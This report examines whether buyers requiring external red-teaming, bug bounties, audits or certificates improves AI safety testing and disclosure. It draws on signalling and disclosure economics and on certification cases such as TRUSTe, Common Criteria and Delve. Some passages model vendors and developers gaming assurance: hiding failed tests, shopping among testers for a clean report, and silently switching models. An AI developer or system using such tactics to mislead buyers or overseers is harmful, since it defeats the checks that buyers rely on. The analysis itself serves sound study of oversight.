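# Buyer Requirements for External Red-Teaming and Bug Bounties in AI: Effects on Safety Testing and Disclosure

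## What buyers of AI cannot see, and the outside tests they can ask for

In external red-teaming, people outside the company that developed an AI system look for ways to make it fail or do harm. In a bug bounty, a company offers to pay outsiders who report flaws that meet stated rules. Both practices came to AI from computer security, and a buyer can make either a condition of purchase. The argument for doing so is that the seller knows more about the system's safety than the buyer does. Outside testing might narrow that gap, and the prospect of a sale might lead developers to test more and publish more of what they find.

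### One city and its benefits assistant

Suppose a city of 300,000 people wants an AI assistant on its website to tell residents which benefits they can claim and how to apply. It buys one from a software company with forty employees. That company rents access to a language model from a much larger AI company, adds the city's benefit rules and its own instructions, and sells the combination. The large company is the developer, the small one is the integrator, and the city is the buyer. The city has a contract with the integrator but not with the developer.

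Before signing, city staff can check the price, contract terms and supported languages themselves. They can test a trial version on a hundred real questions from the benefits office and grade its answers. They can also read the system card, which the developer publishes with a model to report its tests, known risks and safeguards, but the card will not cover what the integrator added.

The city will learn other things only once the assistant is in use. Residents will phrase questions in ways the benefits office did not foresee, the rules will change, and staff will find out how often they have to correct the assistant's advice. Staff will still miss some errors. If the assistant wrongly turns a resident away, the resident will probably not apply, and nobody at the city will know about the mistake.

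The city cannot find out on its own what data the developer used for training, which safety tests the two companies ran before release, which of those tests went badly, or whether the model behind the assistant in October is the one staff tried in May. Even professional evaluators struggle to tell whether a model has changed. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that providers sometimes switch to weaker models at busy times without notice, and that third parties have limited means of detecting the switch.

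Buyers who ask a vendor about an AI system may not learn how well it performs. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 completed copies of the AI FactSheet, a form of 23 open questions that a coalition of US state and local governments puts to vendors. More than half contained no performance results, and one vendor offered "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test data. The answers were voluntary and vendors expected competitors to read them, so vendors might tell more in private to a city with a contract to award. But vendors who build on another company's model said they often cannot see its training data or internal workings, so they could not disclose these even in private.

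The city therefore faces two information gaps, one between itself and the integrator and another between the integrator and the developer. The integrator may be unable to check a promise of safety it makes in its contract with the city. Brundage and colleagues similarly conclude that an audit of a downstream company (here, the integrator) is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model.

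### Search, experience, credence and Potemkin attributes

Economists sort a product's attributes by how a buyer can find them out. A search attribute is one that the buyer can inspect before purchase, such as the assistant's price. An experience attribute becomes plain in use, such as how quickly the assistant answers on a Monday morning. Ordinary use does not settle everything, however, and Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021), in *AI Certification*, apply two further categories to AI. Outsiders can identify a credence attribute only as a trend across repeated observations, or at great cost. They cannot identify a Potemkin attribute at all without information from inside the company. (The name recalls the sham villages of Russian legend.)

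Most AI safety properties are credence or Potemkin attributes. Cihon and colleagues count fairness, privacy protection across many settings, and safety against rare or varied threats as credence attributes. If the assistant gave slightly worse advice to people who write in Spanish, no single resident could notice, but a tester could by asking it a thousand matched questions in both languages. Whether the developer tested its model rigorously before release is a Potemkin attribute, because careless and careful developers can publish the same statement about their testing.

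Security is harder to classify. Cihon and colleagues list it as a credence attribute in their text and a Potemkin attribute in their summary table. Both labels make some sense, because outsiders can attack the running assistant repeatedly and count how often they succeed, but they cannot see how many of the developer's employees have access to the model's files.

Skilled red-teamers and bounty hunters can measure a credence attribute from outside if they get enough attempts. To check a Potemkin attribute, such as how the developer tested its model, the city needs someone the company lets in, because even an excellent red team cannot learn this through the public interface alone.

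### The tests and statements a buyer can ask for

Six instruments recur in contracts and policy proposals, and people use their names loosely.

| Instrument | Who tests | Against what standard | For how long | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External red-teaming | Outside experts, usually of the developer's choosing | Risk areas and questions set for the campaign; seldom a pass mark | One campaign, often in the last weeks before release | The developer; the public sees what the developer publishes |
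| Penetration test | Hired security specialists | Agreed goals and rules of engagement; published testing methods | A fixed period, often repeated | The client; others if the client shares the report |
| Bug bounty | Anyone who accepts the rules, or invited researchers | The programme's rules on which flaws count and how severe they are | Standing or time-limited | The company that pays; others if it discloses |
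| Third-party audit | An outside body, often with access to non-public information | The company's claims, the law or a separate standard | One review, or periodic reviews | The company; others often get a summary |
| Certificate | An outside assessor | The certificate's published criteria | Until it expires or the certifier withdraws it | Buyers see the certificate, seldom the evidence |
| Self-attestation | The seller, if anyone | The requirement that the buyer or regulator sets | Often a single declaration | Buyers see the statement only |

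*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company runs a red-teaming campaign. Staff first decide which risks matter for a new model and pick testers to suit. They then choose which version of the model the testers will get, supply instructions and an interface, and turn the findings into repeatable automated tests. They gave priority to areas such as the natural sciences and cybersecurity for the language model GPT-4, and to misleading pictures and bias for the image generator DALL-E 3. Testers of GPT-4o's speech mode found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice when it answered.

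Which version of a model was tested matters to a buyer. Testers who get an early model without safeguards learn what it can do, but their results may be out of date by release. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that only tests after release cover all the safeguards in production, and by then users already have the product. None of these tests would cover the city's assistant unless somebody also tested the integrator's additions.

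A penetration test is a time-limited, authorised attempt to break into a computer system. The testers combine small faults to reach a concrete goal, such as stealing data, then report the weaknesses they found, ranked by severity, and recommend repairs. For the city, they might attack the web server, the staff login and the database of residents' questions. They could do this well without checking whether the assistant gives dangerous advice.

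*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) describes how bug bounties grew out of conflict between software vendors and the outside researchers who probed their products. The two sides later agreed that researchers would be paid and companies would get time to fix a flaw before it became public. The paper's AI example is Twitter, which in July 2021 offered bounties to researchers who could find bias in its image-cropping algorithm. Bounty hunters choose what to look at, so the number of reports depends on the payment and the rules as well as on the number of flaws.

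In a third-party audit, an outside body checks a company's claims and practices against a standard, often with access to non-public information. That access can include training records, board minutes and interviews with staff, so an audit can assess Potemkin attributes. But Brundage and colleagues found that, as of January 2026, third parties mostly had only black-box access, meaning that they could send inputs to a model and read the outputs. They also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks because companies keep changing their systems.

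A certificate is a third party's statement that a product or company meets a stated standard, while a self-attestation is the seller's own statement that it meets a requirement. Cihon and colleagues treat both as forms of certification. After reviewing seven AI certification programmes and proposals, they judged self-attestation easy to set up but poor at ensuring that claims match the facts, because sellers assess themselves. They add that penalties after the fact can help.

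Brundage and colleagues give examples of both outcomes from product safety. Under the EU's CE marking, a manufacturer may declare its own product compliant, but it must test the product against harmonised standards, keep technical documentation and accept legal responsibility for harm. An accredited outside body also reviews the design of high-risk products. In US aviation, the regulator delegated so much authority that Boeing itself certified 96% of the parts of the 737 MAX, an aircraft whose two crashes killed 346 people. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who acted on the regulator's behalf reported undue pressure from management.

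Kuehnert and colleagues found that city agencies already use SOC 2 reports and ISO certifications as rough guides to a vendor's general practices. For a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant examines how a service company protects data. The agencies had nothing comparable for a model's behaviour, its biases or its fitness for a particular use.

### The 2020 proposal

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) combined audits, red-teaming and bounties in one proposal, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. The 59 contributors came from AI companies, universities and research institutes. They complained that more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles that were not binding and that outsiders could not check. They wanted developers to make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can make more or less likely.

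Auditors would see confidential material and report whether the developer's claims were accurate. Red teams would look for risks the developer had not thought of. Bounties would reward people with no tie to the developer for reporting bias and safety problems. In 2020 Brundage and colleagues still thought of red-teaming mainly as something a company's own staff would do, perhaps with a professional community across companies, and they looked to bounties for outside scrutiny. But they worried that there might be too few bounty hunters to give strong assurance, and that badly specified rewards could draw people to the wrong problems. A year later Avin and colleagues suggested that an independent third party could do the red-teaming, which would also ease antitrust concerns about cooperation between rivals.

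The 2020 recommendations are addressed mostly to developers, funders and standards bodies. Buyers have only a small role, with users among those who could make more specific demands once the mechanisms existed. In their 2026 paper, Brundage and colleagues concede that starting from developers' own claims has a weakness, because checking a claim achieves little if the company claims only that it thought about safety. They ask auditors to apply outside standards as well, and recommend that governments write audit requirements into procurement. They also argue that cautious developers pay for safety work while careless ones make similar claims at lower cost, so buyers need a credible way to tell them apart.

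### The argument in five links

The case for buyer requirements is a chain of five links. In the city's purchase they run as follows.

1. The requirement causes a test. The city writes red-teaming into its tender, and somebody runs a test that would not otherwise have happened. If the developer already red-teams every release, the clause may add nothing. If the integrator cannot get the developer's cooperation, it may produce a test of the integrator's additions and none of the model beneath them, since outsiders' access to models depends largely on the developer's discretion.

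2. The test is informative. A safe assistant and an unsafe one must be likely to get different results, or the result cannot serve as a signal. Penetration testing illustrates the difficulty. Testers who break in easily have shown that the defences are weak, but testers who fail have shown much less, because a better-equipped attacker might succeed. The test must also concern the version that residents will use.

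3. The buyer sees the result. A red team normally reports to the company that engaged it, and the city may be two contracts away from that company. System cards do not reliably fill the gap: Brundage and colleagues found that they frequently mention third-party evaluators only in the abstract, with little about the methods.

4. The buyer acts on it. Someone at the city has to understand the report, and the city has to be ready to demand repairs, pay more for a safer product or walk away. Both vendors and officials told Kuehnert and colleagues that agencies may lack the expertise to interpret detailed technical disclosures. A result that never costs a seller a sale gives that seller little reason to care about it.

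5. The developer changes its conduct. It tests more, repairs more or publishes more because buyers' decisions depend on it. One city is a minor customer of the integrator, which is itself one of the developer's many customers, so the pressure probably has to come from many buyers at once. There is some encouragement from other industries. Cihon and colleagues cite studies of ISO 14001, a certificate for environmental management, in which certified companies were likelier to have the required practices in place, and companies with those practices had better environmental performance. These are correlations, and they could also arise because companies that already managed their pollution well were the ones that applied.

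## When a test result works as a signal

Between 1970 and 1985, economists worked out much of what buyers can learn about quality from sellers' actions and disclosures. Their examples included used cars, job applicants and boxes of apples. The arguments are easier to follow with numbers, so this section uses a small invented market for AI assistants.

### A market without tests

Half of the vendors have a sound assistant and half have an unsound one. A sound assistant is worth $100,000 to a buyer and costs $80,000 to supply, while an unsound one is worth $40,000 and costs $30,000. Only the vendors know which kind they have. Buyers compete with one another, so they pay whatever they expect the product to be worth.

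An untested assistant is worth 70 on average, so buyers pay at most 70. At that price, vendors of sound assistants would lose 10 on every sale, so they leave the market. Buyers expect this, and the price falls to 40 because only vendors of unsound assistants remain. Each sale of a sound assistant would have created 20 of value, but none takes place.

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes this mechanism for used cars. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, so every car should change hands. But at any price p, only owners of cars with quality below p will sell. The cars on offer then have an average quality of p/2, which buyers value at three quarters of p. That is always less than the price, so no car sells.

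The argument applies only when sellers know more than buyers, goods that look alike sell at a single price, and sellers of good products can withdraw. Akerlof adds that trade goes ahead if both sides have the same uncertain estimate of each car's quality. AI developers may be partly in that position, since they do not fully know how safe their own models are. A developer that knows no more than its customers has no private information that would give it a reason to leave the market, although the customers still run a risk. A test whose result only the developer sees could then create an information gap.

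Akerlof also lists institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, brand names and licences. A brand name helps partly because disappointed customers can stop buying. This gives little protection to a city that never finds out which residents its assistant wrongly turned away.

### How much a pass tells the buyer

Suppose that buyers now require a test, which sound products pass 95% of the time. After a pass, the odds that a product is sound are

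odds before the test × (pass rate of sound products ÷ pass rate of unsound products).

If a shallow test passes 60% of unsound products, a pass raises the chance that a product is sound from 50% to 61%. Buyers will then pay about 77, still less than the 80 a sound vendor needs. Sound vendors leave as before, and the test only adds cost. If a deep test passes only 10% of unsound products, a pass raises the chance to 90% and the price to about 94, so sound vendors can sell at a profit.

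Buyers will pay 80 only if they believe the product is at least two-thirds likely to be sound. Half the vendors are sound at the start, so a passed test raises buyers' belief to that level only if sound products pass at least twice as often as unsound ones.

The effect of a test also depends on the share of vendors that are sound. If more than two thirds are sound, buyers pay at least 80 without any test. The deep test prevents the market from failing when the share is between about 17% and 67%, while the shallow test does so only between about 56% and 67%.

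These figures assume that buyers know how good the test is. Buyers who mistake a shallow test for a deep one will pay 94 for products worth 77 on average. Sound vendors then stay in the market, but buyers overpay and unsound vendors make most of the profit.

The figures also assume that the vendor delivers the version it tested. If later updates have more than about a one-in-four chance of making a sound assistant unsound, even a pass on the deep test no longer justifies a price of 80. A city with strong bargaining power could also pay less than its full estimate, but after the deep test it could push the price only about 14 below that estimate before sound vendors start to leave.

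### Who chooses to take the test

When vendors can choose whether to take a test, the choice itself may be informative. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) analysed a similar choice, in which job applicants decide how much education to get and employers can see their education but not their productivity. In his example, one group of workers produces 1 and the other produces 2. Education makes neither group more productive, and each unit of it costs the first group 1 and the second group one half.

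Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers don't get the education if 1 > 2 − y*, and the more productive workers do if 2 − y*/2 > 1. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units therefore separates the groups. A requirement of 1.9 units separates them no better than one of 1.1 and costs the more productive workers more.

The groups separate because education costs productive workers less. Spence points out that this cost difference is necessary but not sufficient. If education came only in blocks of one or three units, one unit would not distinguish the groups, and three would cost productive workers more than they would gain from the higher wage. AI buyers would face a similar problem if their only options were a cheap questionnaire and an audit that cost more than the contract was worth.

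A requirement can also persist without informing anyone. If employers assume that applicants without a degree are unproductive, productive and unproductive applicants alike may find it worthwhile to get one, and employers then can't use the degree to tell them apart. Similarly, if all buyers insist on red-teaming, every vendor could end up paying for a test that doesn't help buyers distinguish between them.

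An AI test can separate vendors even when everyone pays the same fee, because a sound vendor gets more passes for its money. Suppose buyers pay 100 for an assistant that has passed and 40 for any other. The deep test gives an unsound vendor a 10% chance of an extra 60, which is worth 6 on average. It gives a sound vendor a 95% chance of a margin of 20, worth 19. At any fee between 6 and 19, only sound vendors take the test, and buyers are right to trust a pass completely. (The fee here is per sale. A vendor with fifty customers could spread one test over all of them.)

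The shallow test doesn't work as a signal at any fee, because it is worth 36 to an unsound vendor and only 19 to a sound one. Any fee that sound vendors would pay also attracts unsound ones. An easy certificate may even appeal most to the sellers it was supposed to exclude, which is a form of adverse selection.

In Spence's model, employers learn how productive each worker is after hiring and revise their beliefs. Buyers of AI often get no such feedback, so misplaced trust in a test could last a long time. Buyers also differ in what they can see for themselves. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2017) extends Spence's model to unequally informed buyers, which is closer to a market where a bank with its own red team and a city without one buy the same assistant.

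### Why silence should count as bad news

Grossman (1981) argued in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* that, under certain conditions, a vendor that already has a test result will disclose it even if it is poor. In his example, a seller has a closed box that could hold anywhere from zero to a hundred apples. The seller may stay silent but may not lie, and buyers can count the apples afterwards. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers can conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and got a better price. By the same reasoning, they can conclude that the box is empty if the seller promises nothing.

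Buyers therefore assume the product is as bad as it could be, given what they have heard. Any seller whose product is better than that, even a monopolist, gains by revealing its quality. By the same reasoning, the city should treat a missing red-team report as a failed one.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product. He explicitly assumes that buyers can detect withholding, a premise that matters a great deal for AI. Buyers must be able to check a statement such as "I have reported everything I know".

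Grossman's result also depends on demanding conditions. It fails when disclosure is costly, and a red-team report might help attackers find weaknesses or show rivals how a model works, so a sound vendor could have a good reason to withhold it. Buyers must also know what to ask for. Grossman thinks disclosure laws may be useful where they don't, as with a house that could have countless defects. An AI assistant is surely more like the house than the box of apples. But he also warns that requiring sellers to disclose everything material can lead them to publish so much that buyers can't find what they need.

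Grossman proposes a warranty for cases where a seller cannot describe quality in a way that buyers can check. A seller that covers the buyer's whole loss from a breakdown bears the consequences of poor quality, and buyers can be suspicious of a seller that offers less. But both sides must be able to see the breakdown. The city could claim for a day when the assistant was offline, but hardly for bad advice that nobody noticed. Grossman was surprised that sellers do not use warranties more. Schwartz and Wilde (1982), in *Product quality and imperfect information*, are less optimistic. Their results suggest that firms facing imperfectly informed buyers will offer worse than ideal warranties and charge too much.

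### Why vendors stay silent anyway

Buyers can treat a vendor's silence as a sign of failure only if they know that the vendor has a test result. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price but not the firm's future earnings. Later writers build on his work when they study disclosure by people who may have nothing to disclose. Observers then can't tell whether someone who stays silent has bad news or no news.

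Suppose that vendors have already built their assistants and will sell at any price. Half of them have taken the deep test, and sound products are no more likely to have been tested than unsound ones. Vendors that passed show their result and get 94. A vendor that admits to failing gets about 43, since only 5% of products that fail are sound. If it stays silent, buyers can't distinguish it from an untested vendor. About 36% of silent vendors have sound products, so buyers pay 61, and hiding the failure earns the vendor about 18 more than admitting it.

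A vendor that failed the test therefore gains 18 by keeping quiet. Vendors that really are untested lose out, because buyers would have given them 70 if no failures were hidden. As testing becomes common, failed vendors have fewer untested vendors to hide among. When 90% of vendors have taken the test, a vendor that stays silent gets only 48.

If sound vendors need at least 80 per sale to cover supply costs, the untested ones will not sell at 61, and the price of a silent vendor's assistant drops to 40. Concealment is therefore most profitable for software that is already built and costs little to supply to each additional customer.

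In the model in *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023), managers likewise disclose only sufficiently good news, whether the obstacle is the cost of disclosure or doubt about what the manager knows. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* considers a case where that doubt is reduced because some investors learn whether a firm has received information, though not what it is. The more likely they are to learn this, the worse the news that the firm is willing to disclose. This is a reason for the city to ask vendors to list every outside test they have commissioned, with dates, even if it cannot get all the reports.

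The discussion so far concerns sellers, who gain only from good news. Gao and Lu (2024) study an investor who takes a position in a company's stock before publishing evidence about the company. In their model, the investor always discloses the initial evidence, even though the market is unsure whether the investor has any. Someone who can profit from both good and bad news has much less reason to withhold evidence.

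### The best result out of several

A vendor can also mislead by showing a true result and leaving out others. In a second version of his model, Milgrom supposes that the buyer can take in only k of the salesman's N pieces of data, so the salesman shows the k most favourable. The buyer expects this and assumes the data left out are no better than the weakest item shown.

Suppose a vendor may take three independent shallow tests and show a single pass. A sound product almost always gets one. An unsound product fails each test 40% of the time, so it fails all three only 6.4% of the time (0.4³ = 0.064) and gets at least one pass the other 94%. A pass now raises the chance of soundness only to 52%, and the price to 71. The same thing happens when a vendor goes from tester to tester until one gives it a clean report.

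| What the buyer sees | Sound vendors that can show it | Unsound vendors that can show it | Chance of soundness | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | All | All | 50% | 70 |
| A pass on one shallow test | 95% | 60% | 61% | 77 |
| One pass chosen from three shallow tests | Over 99.9% | 94% | 52% | 71 |
| Three shallow tests, all passed | 86% | 22% | 80% | 88 |
| A pass on one deep test | 95% | 10% | 90% | 94 |
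| One pass chosen from three deep tests | Over 99.9% | 27% | 79% | 87 |
| One pass chosen from seven deep tests | Over 99.9% | 52% | 66% | 79 |

Three shallow tests are nearly worthless to the buyer if the vendor picks which one to show, but they support a price of 88 if the buyer sees all three and all are passes. However, 14% of sound vendors will fail at least one test and may lose the sale. A deep test remains more informative when the vendor chooses which result to show, and the price falls below 80 only once the vendor has made seven attempts.

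These calculations treat the tests as independent. If three testers try the same attacks, an unsound product that passes one test will tend to pass them all. Retesting then helps the vendor less, but the buyer also learns less from three published passes. If a deep test costs more than 6 per sale, an unsound vendor loses money on average with each further attempt, while a cheap automated test can be worth repeating.

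The price of 71 also assumes that buyers know about the three attempts. If they believe the vendor took one test, they will pay 77. Milgrom mentions the case in which buyers cannot verify how many pieces of data the seller has, but does not explore it. AI buyers are usually in this position, because they see a report without knowing how many others there were.

### What a certifier would choose to publish

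The tester may have its own reasons to reveal little. Suppose assistants come in three equally common grades, worth 40, 70 and 100, and all of them are already built. A single certifier can learn each vendor's grade. It charges every vendor the same fee and decides what to publish. Buyers assume that a vendor without a certificate has the lowest grade.

If the certifier publishes grades, it can charge 30. Only vendors with the top two grades pay, so it earns an average of 20 per vendor in the market. If it instead sets a standard so low that every vendor meets it, buyers value a certified assistant at 70 and an uncertified one at 40. All the vendors then pay, so the certifier earns 30 per vendor. It earns more by telling buyers nothing because vendors pay to avoid the lower value buyers place on uncertified assistants.

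The vendor with the best product loses out, keeping 40 after the fee instead of the 70 it would keep if the certifier published grades. A rival certifier could therefore win its business by offering to publish them. But rivals could also compete for weak vendors by being lenient, and that competition would not help the buyer.

The result changes if vendors of sound products can refuse to sell. In the earlier market, a sound assistant costs 80 to supply. If every product were certified, buyers would pay only 70, and vendors of sound products would leave. The certifier therefore earns most by certifying only sound products and charging their vendors 20 each. How much a certifier reveals depends on what vendors can do without certification, as well as on who pays the fee.

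### When a developer repairs a flaw

Even a test that informs buyers well may leave the product unchanged. Suppose a developer knows about a flaw and must decide whether to repair it before an outside test. Let M be its total margin, s the share of that margin that comes from buyers who require the test, p the chance that the test exposes the flaw and loses those buyers, and F the cost of the repair. The developer repairs the flaw when

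s × p × M > F.

With a margin of $50 million, a 40% chance of exposure and a repair cost of $3 million, the break-even share is 3 ÷ (0.4 × 50), or 15%. A city that brings the developer $50,000 of margin adds only $20,000 to the expected loss. The repair would break even if 150 such cities had the same requirement.

The developer must also have a profit margin to lose. *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989) starts from a model by Klein and Leffler in which sellers keep quality high to protect profits on future sales. If price competition reduced this developer's margin below $7.5 million, the developer would not fix the flaw even if every buyer required the test.

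The 15% depends on several other assumptions, and changing them moves the break-even share a long way.

| What changes | Break-even share |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 15% |
| Buyers never hear of half the bad results | 30% |
| Buyers never hear of half the bad results, and half of those who do hear stay anyway | 60% |
| The developer hires three independent testers and can satisfy buyers with one clean report | 94% |
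| The developer can repair the flaw after the test, and loses only a quarter of the margin at stake in the meantime | 36% |
| Buyers without a requirement also hear of the flaw, and take away 5% of their margin | 11% |
| The repair also saves $1 million in expected accident costs | 10% |

Tester shopping, in which a developer hires several testers and shows buyers only a clean report, weakens the signal most. Each of the three testers has a 40% chance of finding the flaw, but all three find it only 6.4% of the time, so the developer has at least one clean report to show 93.6% of the time.

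The chance to repair later also weakens the incentive, because a developer that waits pays for the repair only if the test finds the flaw. In the other 60% of cases, it sells the product with the flaw. The formula also assumes that the developer knows about the flaw. If it does not, F has to include the cost of looking, and the search may find nothing.

Finally, the formula assumes that all customers get the same product. Suppose buyers who require the test account for 20% of the developer's margin, and the repair makes the model refuse some harmless requests, which would cost the developer 5% of its margin from everyone else. Repairing the flaw for all customers now costs $5 million ($3 million for the work and $2 million in lost margin) and protects only $4 million. A separate version for the buyers who require the test adds $500,000 to the cost of the work but avoids the lost margin, so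 it costs $3.5 million and protects the same $4 million. The developer therefore builds the separate version and leaves the flaw in the product it sells to the customers who account for the other 80% of its margin.

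## Certificates and required tests in security markets

Companies have bought computer security for decades without being able to tell how good it is. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson used Akerlof's used-car argument to explain why bad security products tend to drive out good ones even where vendors compete.

Anderson thought the problem gets worse when the person who chooses a product doesn't suffer if it fails. Managers often buy from a famous supplier even when they know the product is flawed, because nobody gets fired for that choice. His best evidence on incentives comes from disputed cash machine withdrawals. American banks had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually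 suffered epidemics of fraud, while American banks had much less fraud and spent less on security. The countries differed in other ways too, but the pattern fits the theory.

Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) disputes the comparison with used cars, arguing that sellers of security know as little as their customers. It cites a survey in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of incidents varied widely. But the respondents were security chiefs, who buy these products rather than sell them, and the post concedes that the survey doesn't settle the matter. Anderson and Moore later made the more modest claim that many software markets have aspects of a lemons market.

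The usual remedy is to have somebody evaluate the product or the seller. Several such schemes have run long enough to leave a record.

| Scheme | Who asks for it | Who pays the assessor | What the assessor checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe privacy seal | Nobody; websites apply in order to reassure visitors | The website | A privacy policy and the site's own account of its practices |
| Common Criteria certificate | Governments that buy security products | The vendor | The security claims made for one version of a product |
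| SOC 2 report | Business customers | The seller | The seller's description of its controls, and evidence for them |
| PCI DSS penetration test | Card networks, through merchants' banks | The company that handles card data | Systems that hold card data or could affect its security |
| FedRAMP authorisation | US federal agencies | The cloud provider | The cloud service's controls, partly by attacking it |
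| Cyber Essentials certificate | UK government departments, for some contracts | The supplier | Five kinds of basic technical control |
| CMMC certificate | The US Department of Defense | The contractor | Up to 110 security requirements at the middle level |

In every row of the table, the company being assessed pays for the assessment, so sellers have some freedom to look for a lenient assessor even where buyers impose the requirement.

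### Why untrustworthy websites sought a trust seal

In the early 2000s many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, an organisation that certified their privacy practices. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked whether sites with the seal deserved more trust than sites without it. He used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites and recorded what happened. It gave each web form its own email address and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the programs a site offered on separate virtual computers and scanned them for spyware. (Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.)

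His sample was about half a million of the most popular sites, according to a large US internet provider. Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) failed SiteAdvisor's tests. Of the 528,457 sites without one, 13,148 (2.5%) failed. At that rate, about 23 of the certified sites would have failed. A visitor who knew these figures should have trusted a site less on seeing the seal, since the odds that a site was trustworthy were 39 to 1 overall but 17.5 to 1 with the seal.

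The seal was still associated with lower trustworthiness after Edelman controlled for traffic and the type of web address. Among sites with sign-up forms or downloads, the association was about half as strong but still statistically significant. These checks matter because popular or complicated sites might be more likely both to seek a seal and to fail an automated test.

An untrustworthy site could get TRUSTe's seal fairly easily. TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves, and its rules did not limit how much email a site sent. One certified site, Maxmoolah, promised free gifts, and a single address given to it received 485 emails a week. TRUSTe also did little after certifying a site. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change anything. It had revoked two certificates in ten years.

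The seal was useful to sites because some visitors trusted it. Edelman suggests that people were slow to learn, so the reputation of early members such as Microsoft helped less trustworthy sites that joined later. The membership lists fit this account. None of the 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 members in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. However, Edelman had no record of sites' past behavior, so he assumed that they had always behaved as they did when he studied them.

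TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's findings, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. They could both be right if TRUSTe improved each site it certified, but the sites that applied started out so much worse than others that they remained below average. Edelman measured which sites carried the seal, so his data cannot show whether certification changed them.

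BBBOnLine, part of a long-established business association, offered a competing seal that was harder to get. Applicants had to join a local chapter, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints and go through a detailed evaluation. Of the 287 BBBOnLine sites in the sample, 3 (1%) failed SiteAdvisor's tests, compared with about 7 expected at the general rate. One would hope for fewer failures under a stricter seal, but the difference was not statistically significant in Edelman's regressions.

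### Common Criteria and the choice of laboratory

Unlike website visitors, who never demanded a seal, governments demanded evaluated security products. The US government at first evaluated products itself, under a standard called the Orange Book. Anderson saw this as the standard's great virtue, because the evaluator would rely on the result. A later European scheme made vendors pay commercial laboratories for evaluations, and Common Criteria, the international standard that replaced both, kept that arrangement.

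Vendors could now shop for the laboratory that asked the fewest questions, charged the least or finished soonest. The authorities were supposed to discourage leniency by threatening to withdraw a laboratory's licence. Anderson doubted that this worked. He had been involved in about half a dozen disputed cases and had found the evaluation unsatisfactory in all of them. Those products were already in dispute when he saw them, so his experience doesn't show how often evaluations went wrong.

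The vendor also strongly influenced what the laboratory examined by writing a security target, a document that stated the threats the product should resist and the configuration the laboratory would test. A firewall could thus earn a certificate against threats its own vendor had picked. The certificate's assurance level described how thoroughly the laboratory had checked the vendor's claims, but a buyer could easily misread it as a measure of how hard the product was to break into.

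Anderson noticed that certification could also put users at a disadvantage in court. Suppose a bank produces a digital signature in your name and you believe it is a forgery. A court might order the maker of an uncertified product to give its documents to your experts, but it might be less willing to do so if the product were certified. He suspected this was why vendors of products designed to shift liability onto others were among the most enthusiastic about Common Criteria.

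From July 2002, US policy required national-security systems to use evaluated products. Vendors needed a certificate to make those sales, which gave them a strong reason to pay for evaluations. The US authorities later moved to protection profiles, which set the threats and tests for a type of product, such as firewalls or mobile phones. Buyers can compare two firewalls much more easily when both were tested against the same profile than when each was tested against its own vendor's documents.

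Demand plainly changed what vendors paid for, but whether it made their products more secure is much harder to establish. Vendors with a lot of government business probably had larger security teams anyway, so even a lower rate of flaws among certified products would not show that evaluation was the reason.

### SOC 2 reports and the Delve allegations

Private buyers set a similar requirement. A software company that wants to sell to large businesses usually needs a SOC 2 report, for which an accountant examines its security controls. For a Type II report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period of months. The standard sets broad criteria and lets each company choose controls that meet them, so two clean reports can cover quite different controls.

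Many companies use software to prepare for the audit. One supplier, Delve, which two students left MIT to build in 2023, reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). In March 2026, deepdelver, an anonymous author who claims to work for a Delve customer, alleged in *Delve* (2026) that the company had given customers invented evidence (such as minutes of board meetings that never took place), written the auditors' conclusions in advance, and sent the reports to audit firms that signed them without proper checks.

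The main evidence is a set of leaked documents that includes 494 SOC 2 reports, 493 of which contain the same sentence about security software. All 259 Type II reports state that the customer had no security incidents, made no significant changes among key staff and lost no customers during the audit period. The sentence about incidents is missing the same word every time. Some reports contained the auditor's verdict before the customer had supplied a description of its business.

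Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies the accusation. It says that Delve provides drafts, while independent licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports. It argues that similar wording is normal because companies adopt a common set of controls and auditors supply the templates. It also says that Delve's sample minutes and policies are only starting points for customers to edit.

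Templates could explain why hundreds of companies list the same controls and even share a grammatical error, but they don't so easily explain why the same things happened, or didn't happen, at every company. If each of the 259 companies had a 5% chance of a significant change in key staff, the chance that none did would be about two in a million. However, both sides describe the leaked documents as drafts, so the sentences may have been default text for the auditor to correct. Comparing the drafts with the signed reports would provide much stronger evidence.

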